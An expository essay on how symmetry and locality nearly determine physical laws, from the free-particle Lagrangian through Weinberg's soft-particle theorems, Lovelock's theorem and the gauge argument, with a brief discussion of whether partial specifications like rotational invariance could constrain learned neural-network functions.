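# How symmetry and locality nearly determine physical laws, and whether such constraints could pin down learned functions

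## What it means for constraints to determine a law

A symmetry of a physical law is a change to a situation, such as moving it, turning it or starting it later, after which the same law still holds. During the twentieth century physicists learned to use symmetries to find laws as well as to describe them. They start with every law of some general kind and rule out those that lack the required symmetries, which often leaves very little. In *The central role of symmetry in physics*, Das and Kunstatter (2016) describe this restriction on the form of the fundamental equations as severe, and point to its success in particle physics and in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

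The procedure is attractive when people know some properties of the right answer but cannot write it down. This is the case for neural networks, because training produces a function from inputs to outputs, and for most tasks of interest there is no formula to check that function against. Whether known properties could determine the function, as symmetries nearly determine some laws, depends on how the physical arguments work and on their unstated assumptions.

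### Laws, groups and Lagrangians

A law here is a rule for how a system changes, given its state at some moment. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. Rotations form a group because a turn of 30 degrees followed by one of 40 is a turn of 70, and a turn of 70 the other way undoes it. Invariance means a law or an output stays the same when its inputs undergo a transformation. Equivariance means the output transforms along with the input. If someone rotates a field with two stones in it, the distance between the stones is invariant, while the arrow from one stone to the other is equivariant because it turns with the field.

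Locality means that what happens at a point depends only on conditions at or near that point. For a single particle, the relevant locality is in time, so the rule for this instant involves only the particle's position and motion at this instant, not where it was a second ago.

Physicists usually state laws of motion through a Lagrangian, a function L from which the equations of motion follow. For one particle L depends on position x, velocity v and time t. Adding up L over every instant of a path gives a number called the action, and the particle follows a path on which small detours leave the action unchanged to first order. That condition is equivalent to an equation of motion:

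d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x

The quantity ∂L/∂v is the momentum. If L does not depend on position, the right-hand side is zero and momentum stays constant.

Different Lagrangians can give the same motion. For example, we can add to L the rate at which some function f(x, t) changes along the path, which is called its total time derivative. Summed over the path, this term adds only the value of f at the end minus its value at the start. The paths being compared all share the same endpoints, so the term adds the same amount to each and the motion is unchanged.

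### Candidates, constraints and survivors

A claim that constraints determine a law involves a candidate set (the laws considered before any constraint applies), a list of constraints, and the survivors (the candidates that satisfy every constraint). The same constraints can determine a law within one candidate set but not within a larger one, so the claim is incomplete unless it specifies the candidate set.

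Applying constraints to a set of candidate laws can have four outcomes. Exactly one candidate may satisfy them. One form may satisfy them but contain free constants whose values must be measured. Many candidates with different forms may satisfy them. Or none may, which means that a constraint is false or too strict, or that the candidate set was too small.

For a particle that nothing acts on, symmetry leaves exactly one possible law. Take as candidates all rules that give the acceleration as a function of position, velocity and time, a = F(x, v, t). If all places and times are alike, F can depend only on velocity. If the rule also holds for an observer on a steadily moving ship, F cannot depend on velocity either, since that observer measures a different velocity but the same acceleration. F is therefore a constant vector. If all directions are alike, rotating this vector must leave it unchanged,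 which is true only of the zero vector. So the acceleration is zero, and the particle moves at constant speed in a straight line. This is Newton's first law, and it contains no constants that have to be measured.

### The free particle, from the Lagrangian

Physicists use the Lagrangian to find a particle's energy and momentum as well as its path, and as a starting point for describing particles that interact. The standard derivation comes from the textbooks of Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz. Silagadze (2011) presents and then criticises it in *Relativistic mass and modern physics*.

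The candidates are all smooth functions L(x, v, t). If all places and times are equivalent, L cannot depend on x or t, which leaves L(v). If all directions are also equivalent, L can depend only on the length of the velocity, which leaves L(v²). Countless functions still qualify, including v² and v⁴. Nearly all of them already give motion in a straight line at constant speed, because the momentum is constant and points along v. They differ in how much momentum corresponds to a given speed.

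The next constraint is Galilean invariance, the requirement that the law take the same form for observers in steady relative motion, with time the same for all of them. Changing to an observer who moves with a small velocity u (a "boost") replaces x by x − ut and v by v − u. To first order in u the Lagrangian then changes by

−2 (v·u) L′, where L′ is the derivative of L with respect to v².

This change need not vanish. It only has to be the total time derivative of some f(x, t), and every such derivative has the form ∂f/∂t + v·∇f, in which velocity appears to the first power at most. The expression above already contains one factor of v, so L′ cannot contain another. It must be a constant. With the name m/2 for that constant, and after dropping an added constant that affects nothing,

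L = ½mv².

One form remains, with one free constant, the mass. The symmetries do not fix its value or its sign. To fix the sign, we must also require that the action have a lower bound.

The result depends on allowing the Lagrangian to change by a total time derivative. García (1993), in *Hidden invariance of the free classical particle*, considers motion along a line without this allowance. Strict invariance under shifts in place rules out dependence on x, under shifts in time rules out dependence on t, and under boosts rules out dependence on v. Only constant Lagrangians remain, and their equation of motion is 0 = 0, so this slightly stricter requirement leaves no usable law.

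The textbook argument, however, uses strict invariance to remove x and t, then a looser reading for boosts. Silagadze calls the reasoning "seductive, but only half true" for this reason. For example, a stone falling in uniform gravity has the Lagrangian ½mv² − mgz, where z is height and g the strength of gravity, which depends on position. Raising the whole experiment by a height h changes L by the constant −mgh, which is the total time derivative of −mght. The stone therefore obeys the same law at every height, so the equivalence of all positions does not imply that L is independent of x.

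Balázs and Ván (2018), in *Lagrange-formalism of point-masses*, redo the derivation with the relaxed reading at every step. Sameness of places and times then leaves an arbitrary function of velocity plus a position-dependent term of the kind that describes a uniform force field. They need rotations to remove that term, because a uniform field has a direction and sameness of directions forbids that. With the full group of shifts, rotations and boosts they recover ½mv², so the textbook answer is right although one step in its derivation is wrong. García leaves out rotations on the grounds that they play no role. On a line, his three requirements also admit the falling stone, which his result omits.

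### Changing the group

Replace Galilean invariance by Lorentz invariance, the version in special relativity, and keep the rest. Observers in relative motion now agree on the speed of light c and disagree about time. For a small boost u along the x direction, x becomes x − ut and t becomes t − ux/c². Since durations change too, the quantity to watch is L multiplied by the short time dt. Starting again from L(v²), it changes by

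−u vₓ [ 2(1 − v²/c²) L′ + L/c² ] dt,

where vₓ is the velocity along x. By the same reasoning as before, the bracket must be a constant. Solving that equation gives L = A√(1 − v²/c²), again up to an added constant. At speeds far below c this is approximately A − Av²/2c², which agrees with ½mv² if A = −mc². Hence

L = −mc² √(1 − v²/c²).

Landau and Lifshitz reach the same result more quickly. They argue that for a free particle, the interval √(c²dt² − dx²), where dx is the whole displacement in space, is the only suitable quantity on which all observers agree. Both derivations again leave one form and one free constant.

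Both groups give a free particle the same path, a straight line at constant speed. They give it different momenta, mv in the Galilean case and mv/√(1 − v²/c²) in the Lorentz case, but the difference is tiny for slow bodies. In the relativistic Lagrangian, the first correction to ½mv² is a fraction v²/4c² of that term, which is 2.5 parts in a billion at the earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres per second. Nobody could have chosen between the groups by watching planets with the instruments of Newton's day, or by reasoning about the free particle alone. The deciding evidence came from light. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism contain a fixed speed of light, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the earth's motion on that speed and found none.

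There are more than two options in principle. *Foundations of anisotropic relativistic mechanics* (2008) considers general rules for combining velocities. The Newtonian argument does not carry over directly to these rules because it depends on velocities simply adding.

The result depended on the candidate set as much as on the symmetry group. The starting point L(x, v, t) excludes acceleration, and no symmetry justifies the exclusion. A Galilean boost adds the same velocity at every moment, so it leaves acceleration unchanged, and any function of the squared acceleration a² can be added to ½mv² without violating any requirement. Allowing acceleration therefore increases the possible Lagrangians from one form with one constant to infinitely many forms. Some of them allow strange motion. Under the Lagrangian ½mv² − ½ka², with k a positive constant, a particle with no forces acting on it can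 oscillate forever about a straight line. Physicists sometimes use the larger set. For example, *Classical Dirac particle I* (2025) treats velocity as one of the particle's basic variables, so acceleration enters the Lagrangian. Leaving such terms out is a truncation, which means keeping only the simplest terms of a law, and it needs its own justification.

Locality in time is another condition assumed at the outset. If the rule could refer to the past, it could use the combination x(t) − 2x(t − τ) + x(t − 2τ), which compares the particle's current position with its positions one and two fixed delays τ earlier. Shifts and boosts don't change this combination, so the symmetries would also allow any function of its length.

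### Wigner's hierarchy

The physicist Eugene Wigner, who received the 1963 Nobel Prize largely for his work on symmetry, gave the best-known account of how symmetries constrain laws. The title of his Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles*, names the account's three levels. In a passage reprinted in Brading and Castellani (2003, *Classic texts*), Wigner begins with the idea that the world is too complicated to understand whole, so physicists put most of the complication into initial conditions, such as where the planets happen to be today, and keep the regularities as laws. This separation works only if the same relevant conditions lead to the same result wherever and whenever they occur.

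Laws are regularities among events, and invariance principles are regularities among laws. *A match not made in heaven* (Islami, 2016) expresses an invariance principle as a formula. If events A, B and C lead to event X by some law, then the transformed events T(A), T(B) and T(C) lead to T(X), where T might be a move to another city or another year. Someone who knows the principle can therefore extend one observed connection to a family of unobserved ones without knowing the full law.

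According to Wigner, invariance principles are useful because physicists do not know every law. Islami reports him as saying that if they did, they would learn nothing new from the principles, although they might still enjoy contemplating them. Wigner also insisted that the principles rest on experience, even though relativity made them seem self-evident.

Philosophers disagree about how literally to take the hierarchy. Marc Lange holds that some symmetries are "meta-laws", which govern laws as laws govern events, and would still have held if the forces of nature had been different. He regards other symmetries as by-products of whatever laws there happen to be. Hirèche, Linnemann and Michels (2023), in *Are All Laws of Nature Created Equal?*, find the support in physics for this view more questionable than advocates of meta-laws usually suggest. Physicists can use a symmetry as a constraint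 without settling the dispute, but Lange's distinction matters when they rely on one to find an unknown law, because they need a reason to expect that law to have the symmetry. Its presence in the known laws is some evidence, but weaker evidence if they have it by accident.

For most of the history of physics, physicists started with laws and derived symmetries from them. Newton's equations treat all points and directions alike, but Wigner (1964), in *Symmetry and conservation laws*, remarks that there was little point in emphasising this. Christiaan Huygens was one exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003), he took the equivalence of steadily moving observers as an axiom when he worked out how bodies collide. He assumed that two equal balls meeting at equal speeds rebound at those speeds, then imagined the collision on a moving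 boat. If the boat moves as fast as the balls move relative to it, an observer on the bank sees one ball strike a ball at rest and stop, while the other moves off at the first ball's original speed. Newton listed the same equivalence as a corollary of his laws, though it is an independent assumption.

Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity used symmetry to constrain physical laws instead of deriving it from them. He postulated that the laws are the same for observers in uniform relative motion, and that the speed of light does not depend on the motion of its source. From these postulates and some further assumptions, he derived the Lorentz transformations, which any proposed law then had to respect. Wigner called this "the reversal of a trend". Physicists later applied the method to far less visible symmetries, including gauge symmetry, which allows a separate transformation at every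 point of spacetime.

### Functions with no equation behind them

A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, which training sets by fitting examples. The resulting map from inputs to outputs is called a learned function. A physicist who has derived a Lagrangian can solve its equation of motion and compare the solution with the motion of a real body. But there is no governing equation to compare with a network that detects signs of cancer in microscope slides. Experts have labeled a finite number of slides, and those labels don't give the answer for a new one.

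People still know some things about the right answer. Turning the slide on the microscope stage does not change whether the tissue is cancerous, so the diagnosis should be invariant under rotation. If the program also outlines the suspicious region, the outline should turn with the slide, a property called equivariance. Properties like these form a partial specification, meaning that a correct function must have them but they do not by themselves determine the function. Each one must also be justified independently of the network under examination, much as the Lorentz group had to be justified independently of the mechanics of the free particle. Here the justification comes from knowledge of tissue and microscopes.

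In the terms used for laws, the candidate set is the functions that the network could compute, and the constraints are the items of the partial specification. If every item is true and the network can compute the correct function, that function is among the candidates that satisfy all the constraints. How many candidates remain as more items are added is an open question. There might be only one function left, or one form with a few constants that a modest amount of data could fix. If many remain, it matters whether they agree on the inputs that people care about.

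The free particle is a high standard for learned functions to meet, because symmetry determines almost all of its Lagrangian. The Lagrangian began as an unknown function of seven numbers, three each for position and velocity and one for time. Symmetry across places and times reduced the seven to three, symmetry across directions reduced the three to one, and symmetry under boosts replaced the remaining function with a single unknown number. Symmetry removes much less from a function of images. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 numbers, and rotating it in its plane changes only one angle, so rotational symmetry reduces the 10,000 only to 9,999.

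## What Lorentz invariance and locality fix

A free particle is an easy case because it doesn't interact with anything. Most of physics concerns particles that collide, attract one another and turn into other particles, and there are far more candidate laws for these interactions. Lorentz invariance, combined with quantum mechanics and some form of locality, still rules out most of those laws. The symmetry here includes shifts in space and time as well as rotations and boosts. The arguments below don't all use the same version of locality.

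### The folk theorem

In quantum field theory, fields fill all of space, and particles are bundles of the fields' energy and momentum. Textbooks often start from a known field, such as the electromagnetic field, and apply the rules of quantum mechanics to it. The physicist Steven Weinberg wanted to tell his students why the world should work this way at all. In a 1996 talk, *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, he argued that quantum field theory is the only way to satisfy quantum mechanics, Lorentz invariance and cluster decomposition, which requires that distant experiments give uncorrelated results. For example, the outcome of a collision in Geneva does not change the odds of different outcomes for a collision in Chicago.

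Weinberg's argument starts from Wigner's classification of the possible kinds of particle by how their states change under shifts, rotations and boosts. This classification gives each kind a mass and a spin. Spin is built-in angular momentum, which in the standard unit is ½ for the electron and 1 for the photon, the particle of light. Weinberg then introduced operators that create or destroy one particle of a given momentum. This adds no physics, because physicists can express any operator in terms of these.

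Cluster decomposition then restricts the Hamiltonian, the operator that governs how a quantum system changes in time. The Hamiltonian must depend smoothly on the particles' momenta, apart from a single factor that conserves total momentum, because any other sharp feature would produce effects that never die away with distance. A Hamiltonian meets this condition if it is a sum, over all points of space, of an energy density that depends on the fields at each point.

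Lorentz invariance then restricts the energy density. Physicists calculate scattering amplitudes, which give the probability of each outcome of a collision, by letting the Hamiltonian act at a series of times, and the order matters. But observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two events came first if the events are too far apart for light to travel between them. The amplitudes agree for all observers if the energy densities at points that far apart commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. A field that satisfies this condition, called microcausality, must combine the destruction of a particle with the creation of its antiparticle, so the argument also accounts for antimatter. The symmetry then determines the internal form of each field, up to one overall constant.

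This reasoning has a gap, because Weinberg called a commuting energy density the "obvious way" to get invariant amplitudes but did not prove that it is the only way. The argument also treats interactions as small corrections to free motion, and he said that he did not know how even to state a general theorem. Photons already complicate the argument, since one standard Hamiltonian for electrically charged particles contains a term that connects charges at two separate places at the same instant. This term cancels another that is not Lorentz invariant. Scattering amplitudes also do not describe situations in which particles cannot fly apart undisturbed, such as hot matter or strongly curved spacetime.

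The most serious caveat was string theory, a counterexample that replaces point particles with vibrating strings. It gives Lorentz-invariant amplitudes with probabilities that add up to one, but it is not a quantum field theory in four-dimensional spacetime. Weinberg therefore retreated to a weaker statement, which he called a "folk theorem", borrowing the phrase from the mathematical physicist Arthur Wightman. It says that if a quantum theory looks Lorentz invariant and satisfies cluster decomposition at low energies and large distances, it will very likely look like a quantum field theory at sufficiently low energies. String theory is consistent with this statement, and Weinberg knew of no exception to it.

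The premises changed over the years too. *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (Rivat, 2026) traces the idea to a programme that Weinberg began at Berkeley in the summer of 1963, after years of teaching had made him ask why theories take the form they do. He started from Lorentz invariance, quantum mechanics and microcausality. According to Rivat, Weinberg explicitly appealed to cluster decomposition only from the mid-1970s, and the restriction to low energies reflects his later view that string theory satisfies the same principles. By 1996 he presented microcausality as a result of the argument instead of a premise. Because people have adjusted the claim in this way to fit its exceptions, it is better read as a well-supported conjecture than as a derivation.

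Even if the folk theorem is true, it fixes only a framework, not which particles exist or how they interact. Infinitely many Lagrangians fit that framework. Rivat traces to the same programme the beginnings of Weinberg's later approach, effective field theory, in which physicists write down every term that the principles allow.

### Emitting a very soft particle

Weinberg got much tighter results by considering collisions that also emit a massless particle with almost no energy. According to Rivat, Weinberg was partly motivated by dissatisfaction with the usual starting points, gauge symmetry and the freedom to use any coordinates. Both seemed arbitrary to someone who did not already know Maxwell's and Einstein's equations. He wanted to derive the main features of electricity and gravity without assuming either principle.

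According to *Topics in Asymptotic Symmetries and Infrared Effects* (2019), Weinberg's 1964 paper assumed Lorentz invariance, the masslessness and spins of the photon and the graviton (the hypothetical particle of gravity), and the way amplitudes grow without limit as an intermediate particle's energy and momentum approach values that a free particle could have.

A collision has amplitude M, and each incoming or outgoing particle i has a four-momentum pᵢ, a four-component quantity that combines its energy and momentum. If the collision also emits a photon, that photon is called "soft" in the limit where its four-momentum q approaches zero.

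If an outgoing particle of mass m emits the photon, its four-momentum just beforehand was p + q. In units where the speed of light is 1, a free particle satisfies p² = m² and a photon satisfies q² = 0, so

(p + q)² − m² = 2 p·q.

The amplitude contains one divided by this quantity, which grows without limit as q goes to zero. An incoming particle gives the same factor with the opposite sign. Photons that come from the interior of the collision bring no such factor, so in the soft limit only the incoming and outgoing particles matter. The amplitude becomes

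M × Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ (pᵢ·ε)/(pᵢ·q),

where ηᵢ is +1 for outgoing particles and −1 for incoming ones. The constant gᵢ is the strength with which particle i emits soft photons. The symbol ε stands for the photon's polarisation, the direction in which its field oscillates. This formula holds whatever happened inside the collision.

Lorentz invariance enters through the polarisation vector ε. A massless particle of spin 1 has only two polarisations, but ε has four components, so part of the description is redundant. When an observer switches to a moving frame, ε transforms as a four-component vector but also picks up a multiple of the particle's momentum q. Rivat explains that a photon field without this extra term exists, but Weinberg could not use it because the forces it would transmit fall off too quickly with distance to be the electrical forces we observe.

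The extra multiple of q must therefore have no effect on the amplitude. If we replace ε by ε + αq, with α any number, each fraction gains α(pᵢ·q)/(pᵢ·q), which is just α. The momenta cancel, and what remains is a condition on the constants alone:

Spin 1: Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ = 0.

The total of gᵢ going into a collision equals the total coming out. These constants are the electric charges, so charge is conserved. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) describe this as following from Lorentz invariance alone, but the derivation also requires a massless spin-1 particle whose effects reach long distances.

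For the graviton, with spin 2, the polarisation has two indices, and each particle contributes gᵢ pᵢ^μ pᵢ^ν ε_μν/(pᵢ·q). The unwanted change in ε_μν contains one factor of q, which cancels one factor of pᵢ against the denominator and leaves the other:

Spin 2: Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ pᵢ^μ = 0.

This looks like a new conservation law, on top of the conservation of energy and momentum, Σᵢ ηᵢ pᵢ^μ = 0. Ordinary collisions cannot obey both unless the two are really the same. Suppose particles A and B bounce off each other, seen by an observer for whom their momenta are k and −k before the collision and k′ and −k′ afterwards. The new law then requires

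(g_A − g_B)(k − k′) = 0.

The constants g_A and g_B can differ only if the particles were not deflected. Particles do deflect one another, so the constants must be equal, and repeating the argument for other pairs gives one constant for everything. A particle's coupling to gravity then depends only on its energy and momentum, so light, which has energy, must couple to gravity too. For a slow body, the coupling depends on its mass, the same mass that resists acceleration, so all bodies fall alike. This is the equivalence principle, which Einstein had taken as a starting point for general relativity.

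Each further unit of spin adds another factor of momentum:

Spin 3: Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ pᵢ^μ pᵢ^ν = 0.

Bekaert, Boulanger and Sundell (2010), in *How higher-spin gravity surpasses the spin two barrier*, give the general sum, which has s − 1 factors of momentum for spin s. For the collision of A and B, with energies E_A and E_B, the spin-3 condition splits into two parts. If the particles deflect by any angle except 180°, one part requires g_A = −g_B and the other requires g_A E_A = g_B E_B. Energies are positive, so both constants are zero. They are also zero for all higher spins. Bekaert and colleagues note that the conditions do have nonzero solutions when the outgoing momenta are a rearrangement of the incoming ones, but such collisions are trivial.

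Weinberg's argument is unusually strong because it does not depend on the details of the collision. It also limits the number of gravitons. *Old and New No Go Theorems on Interacting Massless Particles* (2012) considers two kinds of graviton, each of which would have to couple to all matter with its own universal constant. Some mixture of the two would then couple to nothing, so only one graviton would produce long-range forces.

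For massless particles of spin 3 or more, the argument removes only the couplings that survive at low energy, so such particles could still exist and interact at short range. *Old and New No Go Theorems on Interacting Massless Particles* combines it with a later theorem to rule out any interaction between such particles and anything that gravity acts on. But Bekaert and colleagues point out that both theorems assume flat spacetime. If empty space has a suitable constant curvature, scattering amplitudes of the usual kind do not exist and the argument does not apply. For such spaces, the physicist Mikhail Vasiliev found consistent equations that include gravity and interacting massless fields of every even spin from 4 upward. The obstacle in flat spacetime remains, and *Interactions of conformal and partially massless higher spin fields* (2026) puts Weinberg's sum first in its list of no-go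 theorems.

### Lovelock's theorem

The spin-2 argument shows how gravity couples to matter at low energies, but a full theory also needs an equation for gravity itself. Bekaert and colleagues report that if the Lagrangian contains at most two derivatives, Einstein's theory is essentially the only possible local theory of a massless spin-2 particle that interacts with itself. A theorem David Lovelock proved in the early 1970s, extending work by Élie Cartan, leads to Einstein's equation from geometry, without particles or quantum mechanics.

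In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and the metric describes it. The metric is a set of ten numbers at each point from which one can work out distances and durations between neighbouring points. Einstein's equation sets some quantity A^μν, made from the metric, equal to T^μν, which describes the energy and momentum of matter. Lovelock's theorem answers the question of what A^μν could be, given these requirements:

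- It is a tensor, so an equation that contains it keeps its form in all coordinates.
- It is symmetric, meaning A^μν = A^νμ, because T^μν is.
- Its divergence is zero, because matter neither gains nor loses energy and momentum at any point except by exchange with its surroundings.
- At each point it depends only on the metric and its first and second derivatives there.
- Spacetime has four dimensions.

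The only possibility, in the form that *Instability of Schwarzschild Black Holes in Einstein-scalar-Gauss-Bonnet Gravity* (2021) gives, is

A^μν = αG^μν + βg^μν.

Here g^μν is the metric, and G^μν is the Einstein tensor, a particular combination of curvatures. Setting A^μν equal to T^μν and dividing by α gives Einstein's equation. The two free constants, which must both be measured, determine the strength of gravity, since 1/α is 8π times Newton's constant divided by c⁴, and the cosmological constant β/α, which describes the curvature of empty space. Jensko (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Geometric Modifications of Gravity*, leaves the cosmological constant aside and contrasts the one remaining constant with roughly 19 in the Standard Model, the theory of the other known forces and particles.

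Einstein did not find his equation by this kind of elimination. *A dynamical approach to General Relativity based on proper time* (2026) describes how he returned to the right sort of curvature in 1915 after seeing that his earlier equations gave the wrong motion for Mercury. The uniqueness proof came more than half a century later.

*Modified Gravity and Cosmology* (2011) states the theorem for equations derived from an action built from the metric alone. Such an action automatically gives a symmetric tensor with zero divergence, so those two requirements no longer need separate justification. The limits on fields, derivatives and dimensions still apply.

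Any rival to general relativity must violate one of the theorem's premises, so physicists who want to modify it use the theorem as a guide. The table follows the classification in *Testing General Relativity with Present and Future Astrophysical Observations* (2015) and adds non-local gravity from *Post-Newtonian Gravity in Cosmology* (2017).

| Premise dropped | Rival theory that becomes possible |
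|---|---|
| The metric is the only field of gravity | Scalar-tensor gravity, such as Brans–Dicke theory, in which a second field makes the strength of gravity vary |
| No derivatives beyond the second | f(R) gravity, which replaces the curvature R in the Lagrangian by a function of R |
| The same form in all coordinates | Massive gravity, and theories with a preferred frame such as Hořava–Lifshitz gravity |
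| Four dimensions | Higher-dimensional theories with extra curvature terms |
| Zero divergence | Theories in which matter couples directly to curvature, so that bodies need not all fall alike |
| Matter's energy and momentum enter the equation only to the first power | Eddington–Born–Infeld gravity, which matches Einstein's theory in empty space |
| The equation at a point involves only that point | Non-local gravity |

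These alternatives overlap. Physicists can always rewrite an equation with higher derivatives as a second-order equation with more fields. For example, f(R) gravity is equivalent to a scalar-tensor theory. Many theories that violate Lorentz invariance also contain extra fields, but Jensko constructs theories that break the freedom to choose coordinates, or Lorentz invariance at each point, while keeping second-order equations and the metric as the only field.

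Experiments have to decide between the surviving theories and these rivals, and some have set tight limits. In Brans–Dicke theory, a constant α₀ measures how strongly the second field couples to matter, and it is zero in general relativity. Measurements of radio signals that passed near the sun on their way to and from the Cassini spacecraft showed that α₀ is below 0.0035. By 2015, experimenters had also confirmed that different bodies fall with the same acceleration to one part in 10¹³.

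The limit on derivatives is the hardest premise to justify. It plays the same role as leaving acceleration out of the free particle's Lagrangian, and no symmetry requires it. Weinberg saw no reason to suppose that the true Lagrangian of gravity lacks terms with more derivatives or more powers of curvature. He thought these terms were too small to notice in astronomy or particle physics. On that view, Lovelock's theorem determines only the leading part of the law.

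### Symmetry from locality

Locality in Lovelock's theorem means that an equation can refer only to quantities at a single point. Cluster decomposition concerns whether the results of distant experiments are correlated, and microcausality concerns whether the order of operations matters at points that light cannot connect. Newton's theory of gravity shows the difference. Its force fades with distance, which is the kind of behaviour that cluster decomposition calls for. Its field equation, ∇²φ = 4πGρ, relates the gravitational potential φ to the density of matter ρ at the same point, so it is local in Lovelock's sense. Yet if the sun moved, the force on the earth would change immediately, however far apart they were.

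Ruling this out requires another version of locality, which forbids instantaneous signals. It is weaker than microcausality because it does not specify a maximum speed. Two papers from 2020 assume this version, drop invariance under boosts, and examine how much of the usual structure can be recovered.

Hertzberg and Litterer (2020), in *Symmetries from Locality. I. Electromagnetism and Charge Conservation*, start from Maxwell's Lagrangian, put an arbitrary constant in front of each term, and allow the photon to have a mass. This gives seven constants, and choosing convenient units for the fields and speed leaves four with physical meaning. They keep invariance under shifts and rotations in one preferred frame and require the photon to have two polarisations. They do not assume that charge is conserved.

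They test locality by calculating how two sources affect each other by exchanging a single photon. An influence that travels at finite speed appears in the result as division by the wave operator, ∂²/∂t² − ∇² in suitable units. Division by ∇² alone, as in the solution of Newton's equation, means a change in one source affects the other instantly. These instantaneous terms appear for general values of the constants, and cancel only if the photon's mass is zero and the other constants satisfy a particular relation. Those conditions give the structure of Maxwell's theory.

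If charge can appear or disappear at some rate σ, the exchange contains a term in σ² with ∇² in the denominator, so σ must be zero or have a special form that cancels the denominator. In the special case, the total charge still stays constant, and the extra term describes matter that does not interact with photons. Charge is therefore conserved even without assuming boost symmetry. Lorentz invariance does not follow, however, because different kinds of matter could still have different maximum speeds.

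Gravity removes that freedom. *Symmetries from Locality. II. Gravitation and Lorentz Boosts* (Hertzberg, Litterer and Sandora, 2020) repeats the exercise for a graviton with two polarisations. It varies twelve constants, seven of them physically meaningful, and leaves open what the graviton couples to. If signals cannot be instantaneous, the graviton's source must be conserved and symmetric. The symmetry ties the flow of energy to the density of momentum.

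For a single particle with energy E, momentum p and velocity v, symmetry of the source requires Ev = c²p, with the same constant c for every particle. Velocity is also the rate at which energy changes with momentum, v = dE/dp, in any theory with a Hamiltonian. Together these give E dE/dp = c²p, whose solution is

E² = p²c² + m²c⁴.

This is the relation between energy and momentum in special relativity, with the mass m appearing as a constant of integration. Two kinds of matter with different maximum speeds cannot both satisfy it. Such matter can still conserve energy and momentum, but it provides no symmetric source for the graviton to couple to. At this order, the calculation yields both Lorentz invariance and general relativity. A term that general relativity lacks can be added without allowing instantaneous signals only if gravitons do not move at all.

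These results depend on which theories are considered. Hertzberg and colleagues start from general relativity and vary its terms, and they calculate only the exchange of a single graviton. The results also depend on the graviton having two polarisations. Masslessness guarantees that number in a Lorentz-invariant theory, but without the symmetry they have to assume it. They do so because extra polarisations cause problems at short distances in Lorentz-invariant theories, and they expect the same problems if the symmetry is only slightly broken. The papers are therefore good evidence that Lorentz invariance is hard to break slightly once gravity is present, but weaker evidence about theories that never resembled relativity.

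All of this reasoning, including Weinberg's, starts from the assumption that the particles exist. Hertzberg and Litterer remark that nobody knows how to derive the photon or the graviton from low-energy principles, so physicists have to postulate them, as they do electrons and quarks.

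## What gauge symmetry fixes and what it assumes

Weinberg derived the conservation of charge from Lorentz invariance and a massless particle, without assuming gauge symmetry. Textbooks usually work in the opposite direction. They start with charged matter, require the law to stay the same under transformations chosen independently at every point of spacetime, and derive electromagnetism. Hermann Weyl proposed this approach in the late 1920s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025), physicists later used the same principle to construct the Standard Model. The argument seems to derive a force from very little, so philosophers have closely examined its assumptions.

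### The textbook argument

Weatherall and Feintzeig (2026), in *The Geometry of the "Gauge Argument"*, go through the argument for a field φ whose value at each point is a complex number. Such a number has a size and a phase, which is an angle. When no forces act, the Lagrangian is

L = |∂φ|² − m²|φ|²,

where ∂φ stands for the rates of change of φ in time and space, and m is the mass of the field's particles.

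If we shift the phase of φ by the same angle Λ everywhere, so that φ becomes e^(iΛ)φ, the Lagrangian does not change. This is a global symmetry. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that continuous symmetries of a Lagrangian imply conserved quantities, and here the conserved quantity is electric charge. Its flow is the current J = i(φ*∂φ − φ∂φ*), where φ* is φ with its phase reversed.

Now let Λ vary from point to point. Physicists call this a local transformation, although "local" has a different meaning here from "locality". The derivative acts on Λ as well as on φ, and |∂φ|² turns into

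|∂φ|² − J·∂Λ + |φ|²(∂Λ)².

The two extra terms break the symmetry. To restore it, we introduce a new field A with four components and replace ∂φ by the covariant derivative Dφ = (∂ + iA)φ. We also stipulate that A becomes A − ∂Λ whenever the phase turns by Λ. The extra terms then cancel, Dφ changes only by the factor e^(iΛ), and |Dφ|² stays the same. Expanding |Dφ|² gives |∂φ|² − J·A + |φ|²A², so the charged matter interacts with A.

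For A to have equations of motion of the usual kind, the Lagrangian also needs a term with derivatives of A. The combination F_ab = ∂_a A_b − ∂_b A_a does not change under the transformation, because the two contributions from Λ cancel. Adding its square gives

L = |Dφ|² − m²|φ|² − ¼F_ab F^ab.

The equations of motion for A are Maxwell's equations, with the charged matter as the source. A mass for the photon would normally come from a term proportional to A_a A^a. Gauge symmetry rules out this term because it changes when A becomes A − ∂Λ, so the photon must be massless. This argument excludes only mass terms built from A alone. The Higgs field, for example, gives mass to the carriers of the weak force while respecting gauge symmetry.

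### Why let the phase vary?

Martin (2002), in *Gauge Principles, Gauge Arguments and the Logic of Nature*, concluded that the argument is heuristic at best. One of his objections is that nothing requires the step from a global symmetry to a local one. Some textbooks justify the step by relativity, arguing that nobody could change the phase everywhere at once because signals take time to travel. But changing the phase only changes the description, as changing coordinates does, so no signal is needed. Requiring local symmetry also doesn't avoid global transformations, since they are a special case of local ones. Other textbooks appeal to locality, but the original Lagrangian already depends only on the field and its derivatives at a single point.

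In *The Gauge Argument*, Gomes, Roberts and Butterfield (2021) offer a different justification, which they call a Noether reason. They take a general Lagrangian for matter and a force field, with at most first derivatives, and work out what each kind of symmetry implies.

| Force field A in the Lagrangian | Symmetry | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | Global | Charge is conserved, and nothing more is needed |
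| No | Local | The charge current must be zero, so the Lagrangian cannot contain derivatives of the matter field |
| Yes | Global | Charge is conserved, but the equation for A may not fit with this |
| Yes | Local | The equation for A automatically fits with the conservation of charge |

A force field with only global symmetry can have a Lagrangian in which the sum ∂_a A_b + ∂_b A_a replaces the difference F_ab = ∂_a A_b − ∂_b A_a. Its field equation still has the current J on one side, and the divergence of J is zero because charge is conserved. The divergence of the other side is not automatically zero, so the equation imposes an extra condition on A that the symmetry does not supply. Local symmetry prevents this mismatch by allowing the derivatives of A to appear only in the combination F_ab, so the divergence of that side is zero for every A.

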